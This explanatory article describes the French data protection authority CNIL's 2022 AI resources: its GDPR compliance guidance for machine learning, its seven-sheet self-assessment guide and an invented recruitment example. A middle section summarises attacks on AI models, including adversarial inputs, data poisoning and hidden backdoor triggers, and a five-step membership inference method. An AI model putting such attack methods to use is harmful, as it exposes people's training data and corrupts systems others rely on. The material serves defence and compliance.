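# The CNIL's April 2022 AI resources and self-assessment guide for AI systems

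## What the CNIL published in April 2022 and for whom

On 5 April 2022 the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's data protection authority, published a set of resources on artificial intelligence (AI) and privacy. Numeum (2022), a trade body for French digital companies, told its members that month that the CNIL wanted to explain the privacy issues AI raises and help professionals comply with the law. For professionals, the resources contained a page applying data protection law to machine learning and a self-assessment guide, a set of questions organisations can ask about their own AI systems.

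The CNIL intended the material for three audiences, which the news site ActuIA listed at the time. Members of the public could learn how AI systems work or try them out. The second audience was professionals in organisations that process personal data with AI or plan to. The third was specialists, such as AI researchers, data scientists and machine-learning engineers, who wanted to know the state of research on privacy. The CNIL put the material in its website's sections for individuals and professionals, and on the separate site of its innovation laboratory, LINC. The law firm Fieldfisher pointed out that none of it is in itself binding.

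### The regulator, the law and the technology

France created the CNIL as an independent authority by a law of 6 January 1978, partly because of public anger at SAFARI, a government plan for a central database that would have let different departments identify any citizen. In a presentation to universities, the CNIL (2024) described four missions: informing people and protecting their rights, supporting compliance, anticipating new technology, and investigating and sanctioning. Its chair, Marie-Laure Denis, told the National Assembly that in 2023 the CNIL issued 102 opinions on draft legislation and received about 16,000 complaints. For the most serious breaches, it can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI resources are part of its advisory work and are not binding, but they carry considerable weight because the CNIL may later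 investigate the organisations that read them.

The CNIL applies the French Data Protection Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the latter since 25 May 2018. The GDPR governs almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, from collection to deletion. This includes a photograph, a hospital record or a list of purchases if it can be traced to someone. The organisation needs a purpose, which ENAC's *Glossaire IA & RGPD* (2026), a plain-language guide from the French civil aviation university, defines as the precise reason for collecting and using the data. It also needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, and must respect people's rights, including the right to see their data and to object to its use. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment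 (DPIA).

Responsibility depends on who makes the decisions. A data controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a data processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For example, a hospital that decides to build a diagnostic model from its patients' scans is a controller, and the company that stores the scans on the hospital's instructions is a processor.

Machine learning complicates this scheme because nobody writes the system's decision rules by hand. In an explanatory notice for one of its later tools, the CNIL uses the example of image recognition. Developers give a neural network labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring that output closer to the labels. An organisation can then give the resulting model new, unlabelled images and act on its answers. Personal data may therefore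 enter twice, first as training examples and later as new cases for the model to assess.

The CNIL's material distinguishes these two stages as the learning phase and the production phase. Vallet (2022) explains in *AI System Security*, an article for LINC, that developers often expose a model to more data during learning than the finished system will strictly need, because they do not know in advance which combinations of data will prove useful. They can cut the data back once they have chosen and validated a model. Vallet notes that the two phases are harder to separate in systems that continue learning while in use.

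### From ethics to compliance

Before 2022 the CNIL had treated algorithms mainly as an ethical subject. In 2017 it led a public debate on the ethics of algorithms (Panthéon-Sorbonne, 2022). According to a summary by the publisher Éditions ENI, the CNIL's report on the subject proposed fairness (*loyauté*) and vigilance as the two founding principles for AI that serves people. A developer cannot tell from either principle whether particular customer records may go into a training set, or how long to keep them there. The CNIL tried to answer such questions in its 2022 package.

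Other data protection authorities and international organisations had already issued guidance on AI before the CNIL published its resources in April 2022, as the lawyer Nana Botchorichvili noted in *CNIL publishes guidance on artificial intelligence*. The CNIL had no AI department until 2023, when it set one up with five people.

The European Union had no law specific to AI either. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission had proposed one, the AI Act, under which obligations would increase with a system's risk. A paper from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, lists the proposed levels as unacceptable risk, which included behavioural manipulation and social scoring, then high risk, and then limited or low risk. In April 2022 the AI Act was still a draft and only the GDPR was binding. The CNIL could interpret the GDPR and help organisations prepare for the new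 law. According to ActuIA, it designed the self-assessment guide with the future European regulation in mind.

The CNIL published the package nearly eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. LINC's technical examples for specialists come mostly from image classification, face recognition and spam filtering, though they also include language models.

### Material for the general public

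The part for the general public opened with a short introduction to what AI is and what it means for data protection. Its everyday examples included chatbots and the "robot manager" in human resources, according to *La CNIL propose des nouvelles ressources pour comprendre l'intelligence artificielle (IA)*, a summary for teachers by the Académie de Rennes, Brittany's education authority. The CNIL also provided selected books, films and online resources, and a small glossary of AI and machine-learning terms. The Académie recommended these resources because the social stakes of AI were already on the syllabus, both before the baccalauréat and in the technical courses after it.

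The examples suit the general public. Most people have dealt with a chatbot, and a machine that manages staff makes it easy to see why personal data matters, since the employees have something to lose. The glossary was also useful to professionals. The compliance page for them links to the CNIL's definition of machine learning, as shown in the German translation of the page that the site Datenschutz-Praxis carried in April 2022.

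A glossary definition can give a newcomer the term "machine learning" and perhaps a rough idea of learning from data. It conveys much less easily that a model can do very well in tests without having learned the intended task. The package's best explanation of this is in the part for specialists, in the CNIL's *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022), LINC's dossier on the security of AI systems. LINC retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse famous across Europe in the early twentieth century for doing arithmetic with taps of his hoof. Hans was reading bodily signals that his questioners gave unknowingly, not calculating, and he could not answer when he could not see their faces. A model may likewise perform well on data resembling its training examples and badly on anything else. This explanation needs no mathematics and would have served the public well, but readers had to open a technical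 document about attacks to find it.

### Material for specialists

LINC's site dates from 2016, according to the CNIL's ten-year history (2026). The CNIL (2025) describes the laboratory's remit as studying emerging uses of digital technology and data, running experiments, and building prototype tools. For the 2022 package, LINC supplied articles on privacy-protecting techniques, interviews with researchers, and the security dossier.

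One of the articles concerned federated learning, under a title that plays on a French proverb and means roughly "everyone at home, and the data will be well kept". In ordinary machine learning, developers gather all the training data on one server, but in federated learning the data stays where it is. Each hospital in a group, say, trains the model on its own patients' data and sends out only the intermediate results. Software combines these results, and another round of local training begins. Aurélien Bellet, whom LINC interviewed together with Marc Tommasi, works on such methods with the university hospitals of Lille, Caen, Amiens and Rouen. In the University of Montpellier's *Toward Better Data Protection* he calls federated learning part of the solution, but often not enough to guarantee confidentiality. Some of the attacks in LINC's dossier work on the finished model, so keeping the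 patient files at the hospital does not stop them.

LINC also interviewed Nicolas Papernot, a researcher whose work appears repeatedly in the dossier. He and his colleagues showed that an input designed to fool one AI system can often fool another built for the same task, even when the two have different architectures and training data.

#### Three families of attack

The security dossier consists of three articles: a classification of attacks, a method of risk analysis and a set of protective measures. LINC groups the attacks by the attacker's goal and the attack's timing into three families, which it calls manipulation, infection and exfiltration.

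In a manipulation attack, someone feeds a working system an input that makes it go wrong. The attacker may change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, while the classifier gives a completely different answer. LINC gives the example of a stop sign that researchers altered with graffiti-like marks, which an image-recognition system read as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. The same error in a self-driving car would put lives at risk.

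Infection attacks come earlier, while the system is learning, and make it less reliable. The attacker contaminates the training data or plants a hidden trigger in the model, either to damage all its later decisions or to control some of them. In 2016, for example, a group of 4chan users flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with abusive tweets, and in under ten hours it went from imitating an ordinary teenager to producing extremist messages. Organisations that adapt someone else's freely available model face a further risk, because a hidden trigger can survive retraining. In one experiment, researchers planted a trigger in a model for American road signs and then retrained the model on Swedish ones. Its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when signs bore the trigger.

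Exfiltration attacks are the family closest to the CNIL's work, because the attacker is after information, whether the training data or the model itself. LINC divides them into three types. With model extraction, the attacker copies the model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, which mostly harms the owner's trade secrets. With model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the training data, and researchers have recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition system this way. With membership inference, the attacker already has a person's data and only wants to find out whether the developers used it to train the model.

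LINC gives an example of the harm that can come from knowing whose data was used to train a model. Researchers train a model to set the right difficulty level in a game for people with Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who can establish that a certain person's data was in the training set then learns that the person has Alzheimer's.

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have already met. Following a method that Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017, LINC describes the attack in five steps:

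1. The attacker assembles a dataset as similar as possible to the one behind the target model.
2. With one part of that dataset, and leaving the rest aside, the attacker trains a stand-in for the target, known as a shadow model.
3. The attacker runs both parts through the shadow model and labels each output according to whether the example was in its training set.
4. From these labelled outputs the attacker trains a second model, which learns to tell the two kinds apart.
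5. The attacker submits the person's data to the real target and passes the answer to this second model, which gives a verdict.

The attacker only needs to be able to query the target and doesn't need inside knowledge of it. The attack only ever gives a probability, but LINC reports results well above chance. Researchers have carried out such attacks on hospital records, genomic data, and even heavily aggregated data about taxi and metro journeys. Language models were already a concern, and LINC cites one team that extracted specific credit card and social security numbers from such a model. Another team found long passages copied from a training document in at least 0.1% of the texts generated by GPT-2, an early predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT.

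#### How serious LINC thought the danger was

LINC seemed undecided about how urgent the threat to AI systems was. Its introduction quotes a 2019 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2022 about 30% of cyberattacks would involve model theft, poisoned data or deceptive inputs. But its survey of attacks concludes that experts still considered them relatively theoretical and hard to carry out, and LINC notes elsewhere that exfiltration in particular seemed rare in practice. The second view fits the dossier's evidence better. Tay is a real incident, but the stop sign is a research demonstration and the Alzheimer's game is a hypothetical. LINC argues more convincingly that the risk would grow, because AI was spreading into sensitive uses, code and models were freely available, and more people were acquiring the skill to attack them. Few organisations seemed ready. In a small 2021 survey,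 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their AI systems.

LINC adapted its risk analysis from the method the CNIL already recommended for privacy risks in general. An organisation asks who might attack, how, why, what data they would target and with what consequences for people, then estimates the severity and likelihood of each scenario. The possible attackers listed range from state-funded groups to an employee who wants to prove that the system replacing a manual task does not work. Some protective measures are simple, such as checking where a third-party model comes from, removing identifying details before training, and letting users see only the outputs. Others require expert knowledge, such as adding carefully measured noise so that no single person's data stands out. Vallet writes that these measures lower the risk but do not guarantee absolute security.

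Hub France IA (2026), in a white paper on attacks against AI systems, still uses a classification close to LINC's three families, with the headings poisoning, manipulation and oracle attacks. On exfiltration, the CNIL has since moved towards testing. In June 2025 it launched PANAME, a project with three partners to develop a tool for auditing the privacy of AI models (CNIL news page, *Artificial intelligence*).

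### The professional documents and their translations

The CNIL wrote two documents for professionals. The compliance page, titled *AI: ensuring GDPR compliance* (2022) in English, covers the main principles of French and European data protection law and gives the CNIL's position on some more specific points. The self-assessment guide consists of an introduction, seven fact sheets of questions and a list of outside tools. According to the CNIL's *Introduction to the self-assessment guide for AI systems* (2022), the guide is for all organisations that provide or use AI systems, whether they are still planning or have already begun.

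The CNIL released the English versions after the French ones, and not all at once. The English introduction to the guide is dated 24 August 2022, and the English compliance page 21 September 2022. The CNIL also announced the material in English on 21 September, in *Artificial intelligence* (2022), about five months after the compliance page became available in German. This announcement presented only the resources for professionals, whom the CNIL described as controllers or processors wondering how to comply with the GDPR. It left out the films, glossary and interviews that were part of the April release.

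In both April and September, the CNIL invited readers to contribute and said it intended to extend the work. It gave an email address for contributions, and its English landing page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, still carries the invitation.

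## How the CNIL applied the GDPR to machine learning in 2022

The compliance page goes through the main GDPR duties and illustrates most of them with cases the CNIL had already handled. Much of its reasoning depends on separating the learning phase from the production phase. The CNIL treats these as two uses of personal data with different objectives, so an organisation must define a purpose for each and assess each separately.

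The CNIL wants an organisation to set the purpose of its data processing at the design stage, keep it compatible with the organisation's missions, and make it known and understandable. The purpose determines which data is relevant and how long the organisation may keep it. For example, a hospital might train a model on several thousand old scans to find out whether software can recognise a tumour at all. When it later runs the model on a new patient's scan, its purpose is to help treat that patient, and it needs only that patient's data. A single vague purpose such as "using AI in radiology" would give the hospital no way to judge which data is relevant or how long it may keep it.

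### Legal basis and the tax authority's experiment

Each use of personal data also needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, someone's vital interests, or the organisation's legitimate interests. The organisation must choose the basis before it starts using the data. The CNIL warns that "scientific research" is not a legal basis, so a laboratory still needs one of the six. No one may use illegally collected personal data in an AI system, in either phase.

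Separating an AI system's development from its operational use can change which law applies. Authorities that search for criminal offences follow the EU's Law Enforcement Directive for that work instead of the GDPR. But the CNIL considers that the GDPR normally applies when they use the data only to develop or improve an AI system and keep this clearly separate from operations.

The CNIL had already reasoned this way about an experiment by the French tax and customs authorities. The Finance Law for 2020 allowed them, for three years, to collect content that people had openly published on online platforms and search it for signs of fraud. According to Service-Public.fr, the government's information site, the tax authorities could look only for undeclared business activity and false claims about tax residence. The ministry wanted to apply the directive to the whole experiment, but the CNIL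 disagreed in its opinion on the draft decree, *Délibération no 2020-124 du 10 décembre 2020* (2020). It said the GDPR should apply to the learning phase, because the authorities would only build tools and indicators of fraud, would target nobody, and would delete all the personal data at the end. The directive would cover the production phase, when they searched for actual offences. The ministry agreed to change the decree.

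The two phases also differed in scale. For learning, the tax authority planned to use a sample of about a hundred companies and around ten individuals. In production, it could collect any openly published content that matched its indicators. Those indicators would only emerge from the learning phase, so nobody could list in advance exactly what data production would require. The CNIL therefore wanted a separate legal act for production, whereas the government had put both phases in one decree. A year earlier, the CNIL had asked in its *Délibération n° 2019-114 du 12 septembre 2019* (2019) for an interim report to itself and Parliament once learning was over. Separating the phases in this way lets a regulator check a system before it affects people.

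Separating the phases does not resolve a broader objection that the CNIL raised in 2019. The authorities would collect data about everyone before looking for grounds for suspicion, and people who knew this might speak less freely online. The CNIL insisted that the results should only guide investigators and never trigger automatic audits, and the ministry committed to this. The compliance page repeats the limit without naming the authority, and adds that the system must not produce decisions directly enforceable against taxpayers.

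Another administration planned the separation from the start of its project. One decree would authorise the learning phase and, if the results were satisfactory, a second would govern how professionals and the public used the resulting reference framework. The project was probably DataJust, which Vallet (2024) describes in *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données* as an attempt to create a reference framework for compensating victims of bodily injury.

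### Reusing data and informing people

An organisation can collect data specifically for training or reuse data it already has. If it reuses data, it must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It must also inform the people concerned before collecting the data, or within a month of receiving it if the data comes from someone else. Otherwise people cannot exercise their other rights. The CNIL allows exceptions where the organisation did not collect the data directly and can show that informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as may happen in scientific research.

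Researchers working on computer vision, for example, wanted to reuse surveillance footage to study how crowds move. The CNIL's staff accepted this in the context of that particular request, on two conditions. The researchers had to collect the images within the one month that the law allowed operators to keep them, and the people filmed had to be told about the reuse. The time limit meant that researchers could not build an archive of footage that operators should already have deleted, even for useful research.

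The duty to inform still applies once a system is in use, when people need to know how it makes decisions about them. The CNIL inspected a platform where school-leavers pre-registered for the first year of higher education. It found that the administration running the platform gave too little information about the algorithm that ranked applicants and assigned them to institutions. French law entitles people to know and challenge the logic behind an automated decision that has legal effects for them. The CNIL ordered the administration to stop making such decisions by automated processing alone and to have a person consider applicants' observations.

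### How much data, and for how long

Machine learning often improves with more data, but the GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits an organisation to the data it needs. The CNIL argues that this principle does not by itself prevent the use of large datasets. It recommends that developers first experiment with fictitious data that has the same structure as the real data, then estimate how much real data they need and weigh that amount against the purpose. It also advises them to replace or mask identifying details, restrict access, and record where the data came from and how they sampled and cleaned it.

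The CNIL refused a pharmaceutical company's request to process the records of all active patients at the centres taking part in a study to identify variables that help explain prostate cancer. These included hundreds of millions of records from people without prostate cancer, some of them women. The CNIL acknowledged that a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, needs examples of people without the disease as well as people with it. But it found the request disproportionate and the extra data unnecessary for an effective system. For example, a model could classify all the women's records correctly from the patient's sex alone, without learning anything about the cancer.

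The several hundred million records cannot each represent a different French patient, since France has fewer than 70 million inhabitants. Perhaps the figure counts several records per patient or includes centres abroad. It is not an error in the English version of September 2022, because the CNIL's *KI* (2022), the German translation of the April text, also gives several hundred million. The CNIL's reasoning would hold for a far smaller number.

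The CNIL is more flexible about the amount and variety of data during learning than in production, provided the organisation adds safeguards proportionate to the risk, such as setting time limits and limiting access to a small group of authorised staff. In production, the organisation should keep only the types of data that learning has shown to be essential. In health care, developers must complete formalities with the CNIL for the research phase, such as obtaining an authorisation, but a hospital using the finished system in patient care does not have to.

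Organisations may also need to keep data longer for AI than for other purposes, for instance to train new systems or to check whether performance declines. The CNIL accepts this if they plan the checks explicitly and select suitable data for them. A general wish to measure performance over time does not justify keeping all the data.

### Systems that keep learning

A system that keeps learning from use may retrain on production data every few hours, days or months, so data used to serve a customer may later be used to train the model. The CNIL asks whether organisations can always separate these two purposes, and how a supplier and its customer should divide responsibility. It gives no general answer to the first question, and says only that separation had been possible in every case on which it had ruled, even where training and use were intertwined.

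The CNIL's main example is a voice assistant. The assistant processes a recording to carry out the user's request, and the company may later have the recording annotated as a new training example. These two uses are fairly easy to separate, because the assistant can answer without the annotation. They are harder to separate in a spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message, since the same click removes the message and corrects the model.

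The company behind the filter could still define two purposes for that click and find a legal basis for each. But it would struggle to follow the CNIL's advice on minimisation, which is to finish the learning phase before narrowing the data and deploying the system, because a system that learns continuously never finishes that phase. The distinction therefore works better as a separation of purposes than as a sequence in time.

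The CNIL says a supplier that handles data on a customer's behalf may reuse it to improve its own system if the customer authorises this and the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The supplier must also inform people, respect their rights and make sure the new processing complies with the law. The CNIL's later *AI system development* recommendations also cover systems that learn continuously from usage data.

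### Whether a model is personal data

The GDPR clearly applies to a training dataset that contains personal data, but whether it applied to the resulting model was less certain. In 2022 the CNIL held that a model trained on personal data is not personal data by default, a position it later changed. It recognised that some models do contain personal data, either because of how they are built or by accident.

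A support vector machine (SVM) can contain personal data by construction. An SVM separates two classes, such as patients with and without a disease, by finding the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Most training examples lie well away from the boundary and have no influence on its final position. The ones that do, on the edge of the margin or beyond it on the wrong side, are the support vectors. To classify a new case *x*, the model calculates

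*f*(*x*) = Σ *αᵢ yᵢ K*(*xᵢ*, *x*) + *b*

where *xᵢ* is a training example, *yᵢ* is its class (+1 or −1), *αᵢ* is the weight it received in training, *K* measures how similar two cases are, and *b* is a constant. The sign of *f*(*x*) gives the predicted class. Every example that is not a support vector has a weight of zero, so the developer can discard it. The support vectors generally have to stay, because the model compares each new case with them. If the examples are patients, the model therefore stores some patients' actual measurements. The simplest SVMs, which use a straight boundary, are an exception, as the developer can combine the support vectors into one set of weights and then delete them.

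Large language models can accidentally memorise personal data, a problem that LINC's dossier also describes. The CNIL named GPT-3 and BERT among the models affected, and thought that the possibility of extracting this data called the very nature of models into question.

Even a model that contains no personal data must be trained on data that was used lawfully. The CNIL noted that some regulators, including the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. The CNIL's April text linked to the FTC's March 2022 action over sensitive data about children against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers.

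### Erasure requests and successful attacks

People can ask an organisation to correct or erase their data in the training set and in production, including the system's outputs. Their rights over the model itself are weaker. Where a model contains training data by design, the CNIL says people can exercise their rights over it, as far as the technology allows and the organisation can identify them. Where the model has memorised data by accident, exercising those rights may be difficult or impossible.

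Identification is an obstacle to requests from people exercising their data rights because the GDPR does not require an organisation to collect or keep extra information just to work out whose data it holds. An organisation may decline a request if it shows that it cannot identify the person, who can then supply further details. The CNIL expected people to do so when, for instance, they felt that an AI system was treating them in a particular way.

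The CNIL concluded that an organisation that erases someone's training data does not necessarily have to correct or delete the model as well. For a support vector machine, this is reasonable if the person's record was not a support vector, since retraining without it would give the same boundary. If it was, the record may still be inside the model, and deleting only the copy in the dataset would leave the person's data in use. An organisation may also not know that its model has memorised a telephone number. The 2022 position was practical for developers, who would otherwise have had to retrain a model after each request, but it gave the least help to people whose data was hardest to find.

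The CNIL considered that obtaining information about people through membership inference or model inversion might be a data breach. In that case, the organisation had to withdraw the model as soon as possible, and notify the data protection authority if people's rights and freedoms were likely to be at risk. The English page also lists "evasion" among these privacy attacks. This seems to be a translation error, because evasion normally means tricking a model into a wrong answer, and the German version has "exfiltration", which fits the context.

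This is hard to reconcile with the default position, because a developer could treat a model as free of personal data until an attack succeeded, and then have to handle the same model as the source of a breach. The CNIL tried to reduce the problem by recommending measures to protect models before any attack. It had also encountered the question through a federated learning project in its "sandbox", a programme of support for selected projects.

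### What the CNIL asked of a facial recognition trial

Separating the phases also matters for testing, because a system that performs well in the learning phase may still perform poorly in production. The people it is used on may differ from those in its training data, or repeated retraining may make it worse. The CNIL wanted developers to test whether their approach worked, watch for deterioration and check that the deployed system met the need they had built it for.

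The CNIL demanded that the report on a facial recognition trial include a thorough assessment protocol. The organisers had to use performance measures that scientists commonly use, and systematically analyse the system's errors and their practical effects. They also had to describe the conditions of the trial, such as the time of day, the weather, image quality and anything blocking the camera's view. The CNIL also asked about the risk of discrimination, which can arise from unrepresentative training data, from data that accurately reflects an unequal society, or from flaws in the algorithm.

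Finally, the organisers had to consider what the results would mean in real operations. The CNIL gave the example of a 10% "false positive rate", which has different consequences for 10 alerts than for 1,000. If 10% of alerts are false, 10 alerts include 1 false alarm and 1,000 include 100. Staff can easily check one false alarm, but 100 would take up much of their time and lead them to stop many innocent people.

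The example is sound, but "false positive rate" is the wrong term for it. In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of people *not* on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags. The CNIL was describing the share of alerts that are false, often called the false discovery rate. Suppose that 10,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system gives 10 alerts and one is false, 10% of its alerts are wrong, but its false positive rate is only 1 in 9,990, or about 0.01%. If the false positive rate were actually 10%, the system would flag 999 people who are not on the watchlist. Even if it also flagged all 10 people who are on it, about 99% of its alerts would be false.

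## How the self-assessment guide works

The CNIL based the questions in its self-assessment guide on good practice and recent research, and wrote them to fit any sector and any type of AI system, whether planned or already under way. The guide has about 200 questions on seven fact sheets. The English versions of the sheets are dated from 24 August to 14 September 2022.

On the index page of its *Self-assessment guide for artificial intelligence (AI) systems*, the CNIL invites organisations to assess the "maturity" of their systems under the GDPR. The guide has no score, levels or pass mark, although "maturity" suggests a scale. Organisations answer in private, and the CNIL collects nothing. This probably makes frank answers more likely, but it also means the CNIL will not notice poor ones. An organisation that wants the CNIL to analyse its system must make a formal request, for example for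 advice. The guide does not replace other law, such as sector-specific rules or civil liability.

### Providers and users

The CNIL defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, to market it or put it into service under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. A user is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-business purposes. An "end user" is the individual the system affects. If an employer buys software to rank job applications, the seller is the provider, the employer is the user and the applicants are the end users. A bank that builds a fraud detector for its own use is both provider and user.

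The CNIL says that providers and users can each be a data controller, a data processor or both, depending on the case, so the provider and user labels do not determine who is responsible under the GDPR. The employer would normally be the controller for its recruitment, because it decides why and how to rank the applicants. The seller might be only a processor while it runs the ranking on the employer's instructions, but it would probably become a controller if it kept the applications to improve its own product.

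### Before a system goes into use

Fact sheet 1, *Asking the right questions before using an artificial intelligence system* (CNIL, 2022), helps a controller decide whether to use AI at all. The controller should answer its questions before the design stage. The CNIL asks what the AI system would replace and why, and whether its advantages over other solutions outweigh the added risks. It also asks whether the organisation plans a second assessment for the production phase. Some questions are practical, such as whether someone will be available to deal with problems during the holidays.

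The next decision is whether a dataset is legally and statistically fit for training. In fact sheet 2, the CNIL's *Collecting and qualifying training data* (2022), the controller must state its legal basis and whether any reused database was compiled lawfully. It must also explain how it knows that the data represents the people the system will be used on. The CNIL also asks for a study of proxies, which are variables that indirectly reveal a characteristic. For example, a model that never receives an applicant's sex may still infer it from a career break or the name of a school. The CNIL acknowledges that methods for correcting bias are still experimental.

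Fact sheet 3, the CNIL's *Developing and training an algorithm* (2022), helps a provider decide whether a system works well enough to be used outside the laboratory. The CNIL wants the performance measures to reflect the consequences for people. For example, it considers false negatives worse than false positives in a test for a contagious disease, because an infected person who gets a negative result may infect others. It also asks whether errors are more frequent for people of a particular gender, and whether the test conditions resemble those of actual use. The sheet is also relevant to buyers, who may be liable if the processing breaches the GDPR, even though someone else built the system.

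### Human control during use

The index page gives fact sheet 4 the subtitle "Guaranteeing the quality and transparency of the system when in use", with a spelling mistake corrected here. The sheet's own page carries the subtitle of fact sheet 7 by mistake. In this fourth sheet, the CNIL's *Using an AI system in production* (2022), the organisation has to decide how people will keep control of a working system. The CNIL distinguishes three forms of human oversight:

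- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. A recruiter might confirm or overturn each rejection the software proposes.
- With a human on the loop, people can intervene during design and then monitor the system's operation. The recruiter would not approve individual rankings, but would watch the results and have the software corrected.
- With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it. A head of personnel might refuse to use the software for senior posts.

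An organisation can combine these forms, and the CNIL does not say which one a given system needs. The choice matters legally. If a head of personnel only decides when to switch the software on, each rejection is still an automated decision.

Human review may add little if the reviewer approves whatever the system proposes. The CNIL asks how the organisation has dealt with automation bias, the tendency to trust automated processes too much, and what mechanisms compensate for it, but it doesn't suggest any. An employer could, for example, ask recruiters to assess some applications before they see the software's ranking, then check how often they change their minds afterwards. If they almost always move towards the ranking, their review is not very independent.

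The CNIL also asks whether the people in charge have enough time, training and information, and whether the organisation could use logs to explain a particular decision later. The organisation should keep only the log data it needs for this, and only for a justified period, because logs may intrude on the privacy of staff and of the people affected.

### Security, rights and documentation

Fact sheet 5, the CNIL's *Securing the processing* (2022), helps an organisation decide whether its protection matches the risks. The CNIL asks whether the risk analysis covers attacks specific to AI, whether staff could detect attempted membership inference from the logs, and how quickly they could restore the last working version. It also asks whether the model's parameters count as personal data and so need to be protected accordingly.

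In fact sheet 6, the CNIL's *Ensuring individuals can fully exercise their rights* (2022), an organisation using the guide considers whether people can understand and challenge what its system does to them. It must say, for example, whether they can easily object to the use of their data in both the learning and production phases. Other questions go beyond data protection in the narrow sense, such as whether a product might become addictive or make harassment easier.

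The most important questions on this sheet concern Article 22 of the GDPR. With certain exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If no exception applies, the CNIL says a human must confirm or replace the automated decision. The CNIL asks whether a system makes such decisions "by design or in practice", so an organisation cannot answer no just because its written procedure mentions a human. It also asks whether people who refuse an automated decision keep the same opportunities as everyone else.

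Fact sheet 7, the CNIL's *Achieving compliance* (2022), is by far the shortest, with eight questions. It helps an organisation check whether it can demonstrate what it claimed on the other sheets. The CNIL asks whether the organisation has carried out a DPIA, whether a third party has certified the system, and whether the documentation reaches everyone who needs it, possibly including the people whose data the system uses. The sheet does not restate when a DPIA is compulsory, so an organisation that has not carried one out must look elsewhere to find out whether it is in breach.

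### An invented example: 1,000 job applications

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for similar jobs. It buys a tool that ranks the applications, and its staff read only the top 100. The CNIL describes a similar case on its rights sheet, where an algorithm places some CVs at the end of a queue too long for anyone to check.

No person makes a decision about the other 900 applicants, though the employer may believe that the tool only assists its staff because a person chooses whom to interview. The CNIL's *Guide Recrutement* (2023), which covers data protection in recruitment, treats applicants in this position as excluded by the software alone. Under the same guide, a decision may also count as taken without human intervention if a person accepts an algorithm's proposal and the organisation cannot give the reasons for it.

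Under Article 22, the employer has few ways to justify rejecting 900 people like this. The CNIL lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and specific legal authorisation. In recruitment, the CNIL considers consent rarely valid, because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. It also found no French law that specifically authorised such decisions in recruitment. The employer must therefore show that automated sorting is necessary to enter into the employment contract. Whether it is necessary depends largely on the number of applications. According to the CNIL, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, requires an "exceptionally high" number.

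It is not clear that 1,000 is enough. The CNIL's *Projet de guide Recrutement* (2021), the consultation draft of its recruitment guide, gives an example of good practice involving several tens of thousands of applications for an executive assistant post. In the final version of 2023, the same example has several hundred. The final version would favour the employer, but several hundred seems low for an "exceptionally high" number. At two minutes each, staff could read the remaining 900 applications in 30 hours, less than one person's working week in France, so the employer would do better to have them read than to rely on the exception.

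If it relies on the exception, it must tell applicants about the automated decision and let them ask a person to review it. The CNIL wants recruiters to announce the date when applicants should assume that the software has rejected them, and the deadline for requesting a review. Both dates should fall before recruitment ends. Only the 900 would have the right to this review, because a person has already considered the others.

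In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case followed a complaint the CNIL received in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that Uber would appeal and said its policies included human reviews. French recruiters may also face closer scrutiny, since recruitment is one of the CNIL's three inspection priorities for 2026, according to the consultancy DPO Consulting's *CNIL 2026 Priorities* (2026).

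#### Errors hidden by an average

The tool may also miss suitable applicants from one group more often than from another. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, 40 of them men and 20 women. The tool leaves 4 of these men and 5 of these women out of the top 100, so it misses 10% of the suitable men and 25% of the suitable women. The seller could still truthfully say that it finds 85% of suitable applicants, or 51 of the 60. The employer would see the difference only if it answered the development sheet's question about errors by gender.

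The employer also needs to know which of the unread applicants were suitable, but it cannot learn this from the ranking. Reading a random sample of 100 would not help much, because only 9 of the 900 are suitable and the sample would contain one of them on average. A better test would be to run the tool on an earlier recruitment round in which staff read every application without seeing a ranking. At least two people should have judged each application independently, because otherwise one recruiter's prejudice could become the standard for measuring the tool.

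Even then, the numbers are small. If the tool missed nine suitable people at random, five or more of them would be women about one time in eight. The gap is a good reason to test the tool on more applications, but it does not prove that the tool discriminates.

| Problem | Relevant fact sheets | Evidence for a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads 900 applications | Need (1), production (4), rights (6) | Records of which applications staff opened, an estimate of the time needed to read the rest, and a working review procedure |
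| The tool misses more suitable women than men | Training data (2), development (3) | Error rates for each sex on applications that people judged independently, and a study of possible proxies |
| Staff cannot explain the ranking | Production (4), documentation (7) | The seller's documentation, and logs from which staff can reconstruct individual results |

The CNIL asks on the training-data sheet whether an organisation could avoid collecting sensitive data, and on the development sheet whether errors depend on personal characteristics. Without data on those characteristics, an organisation cannot easily check for such errors. Employers, for example, usually know an applicant's sex but seldom record ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects as sensitive data. The guide leaves organisations to resolve this conflict.

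#### The CNIL's own recruitment cases

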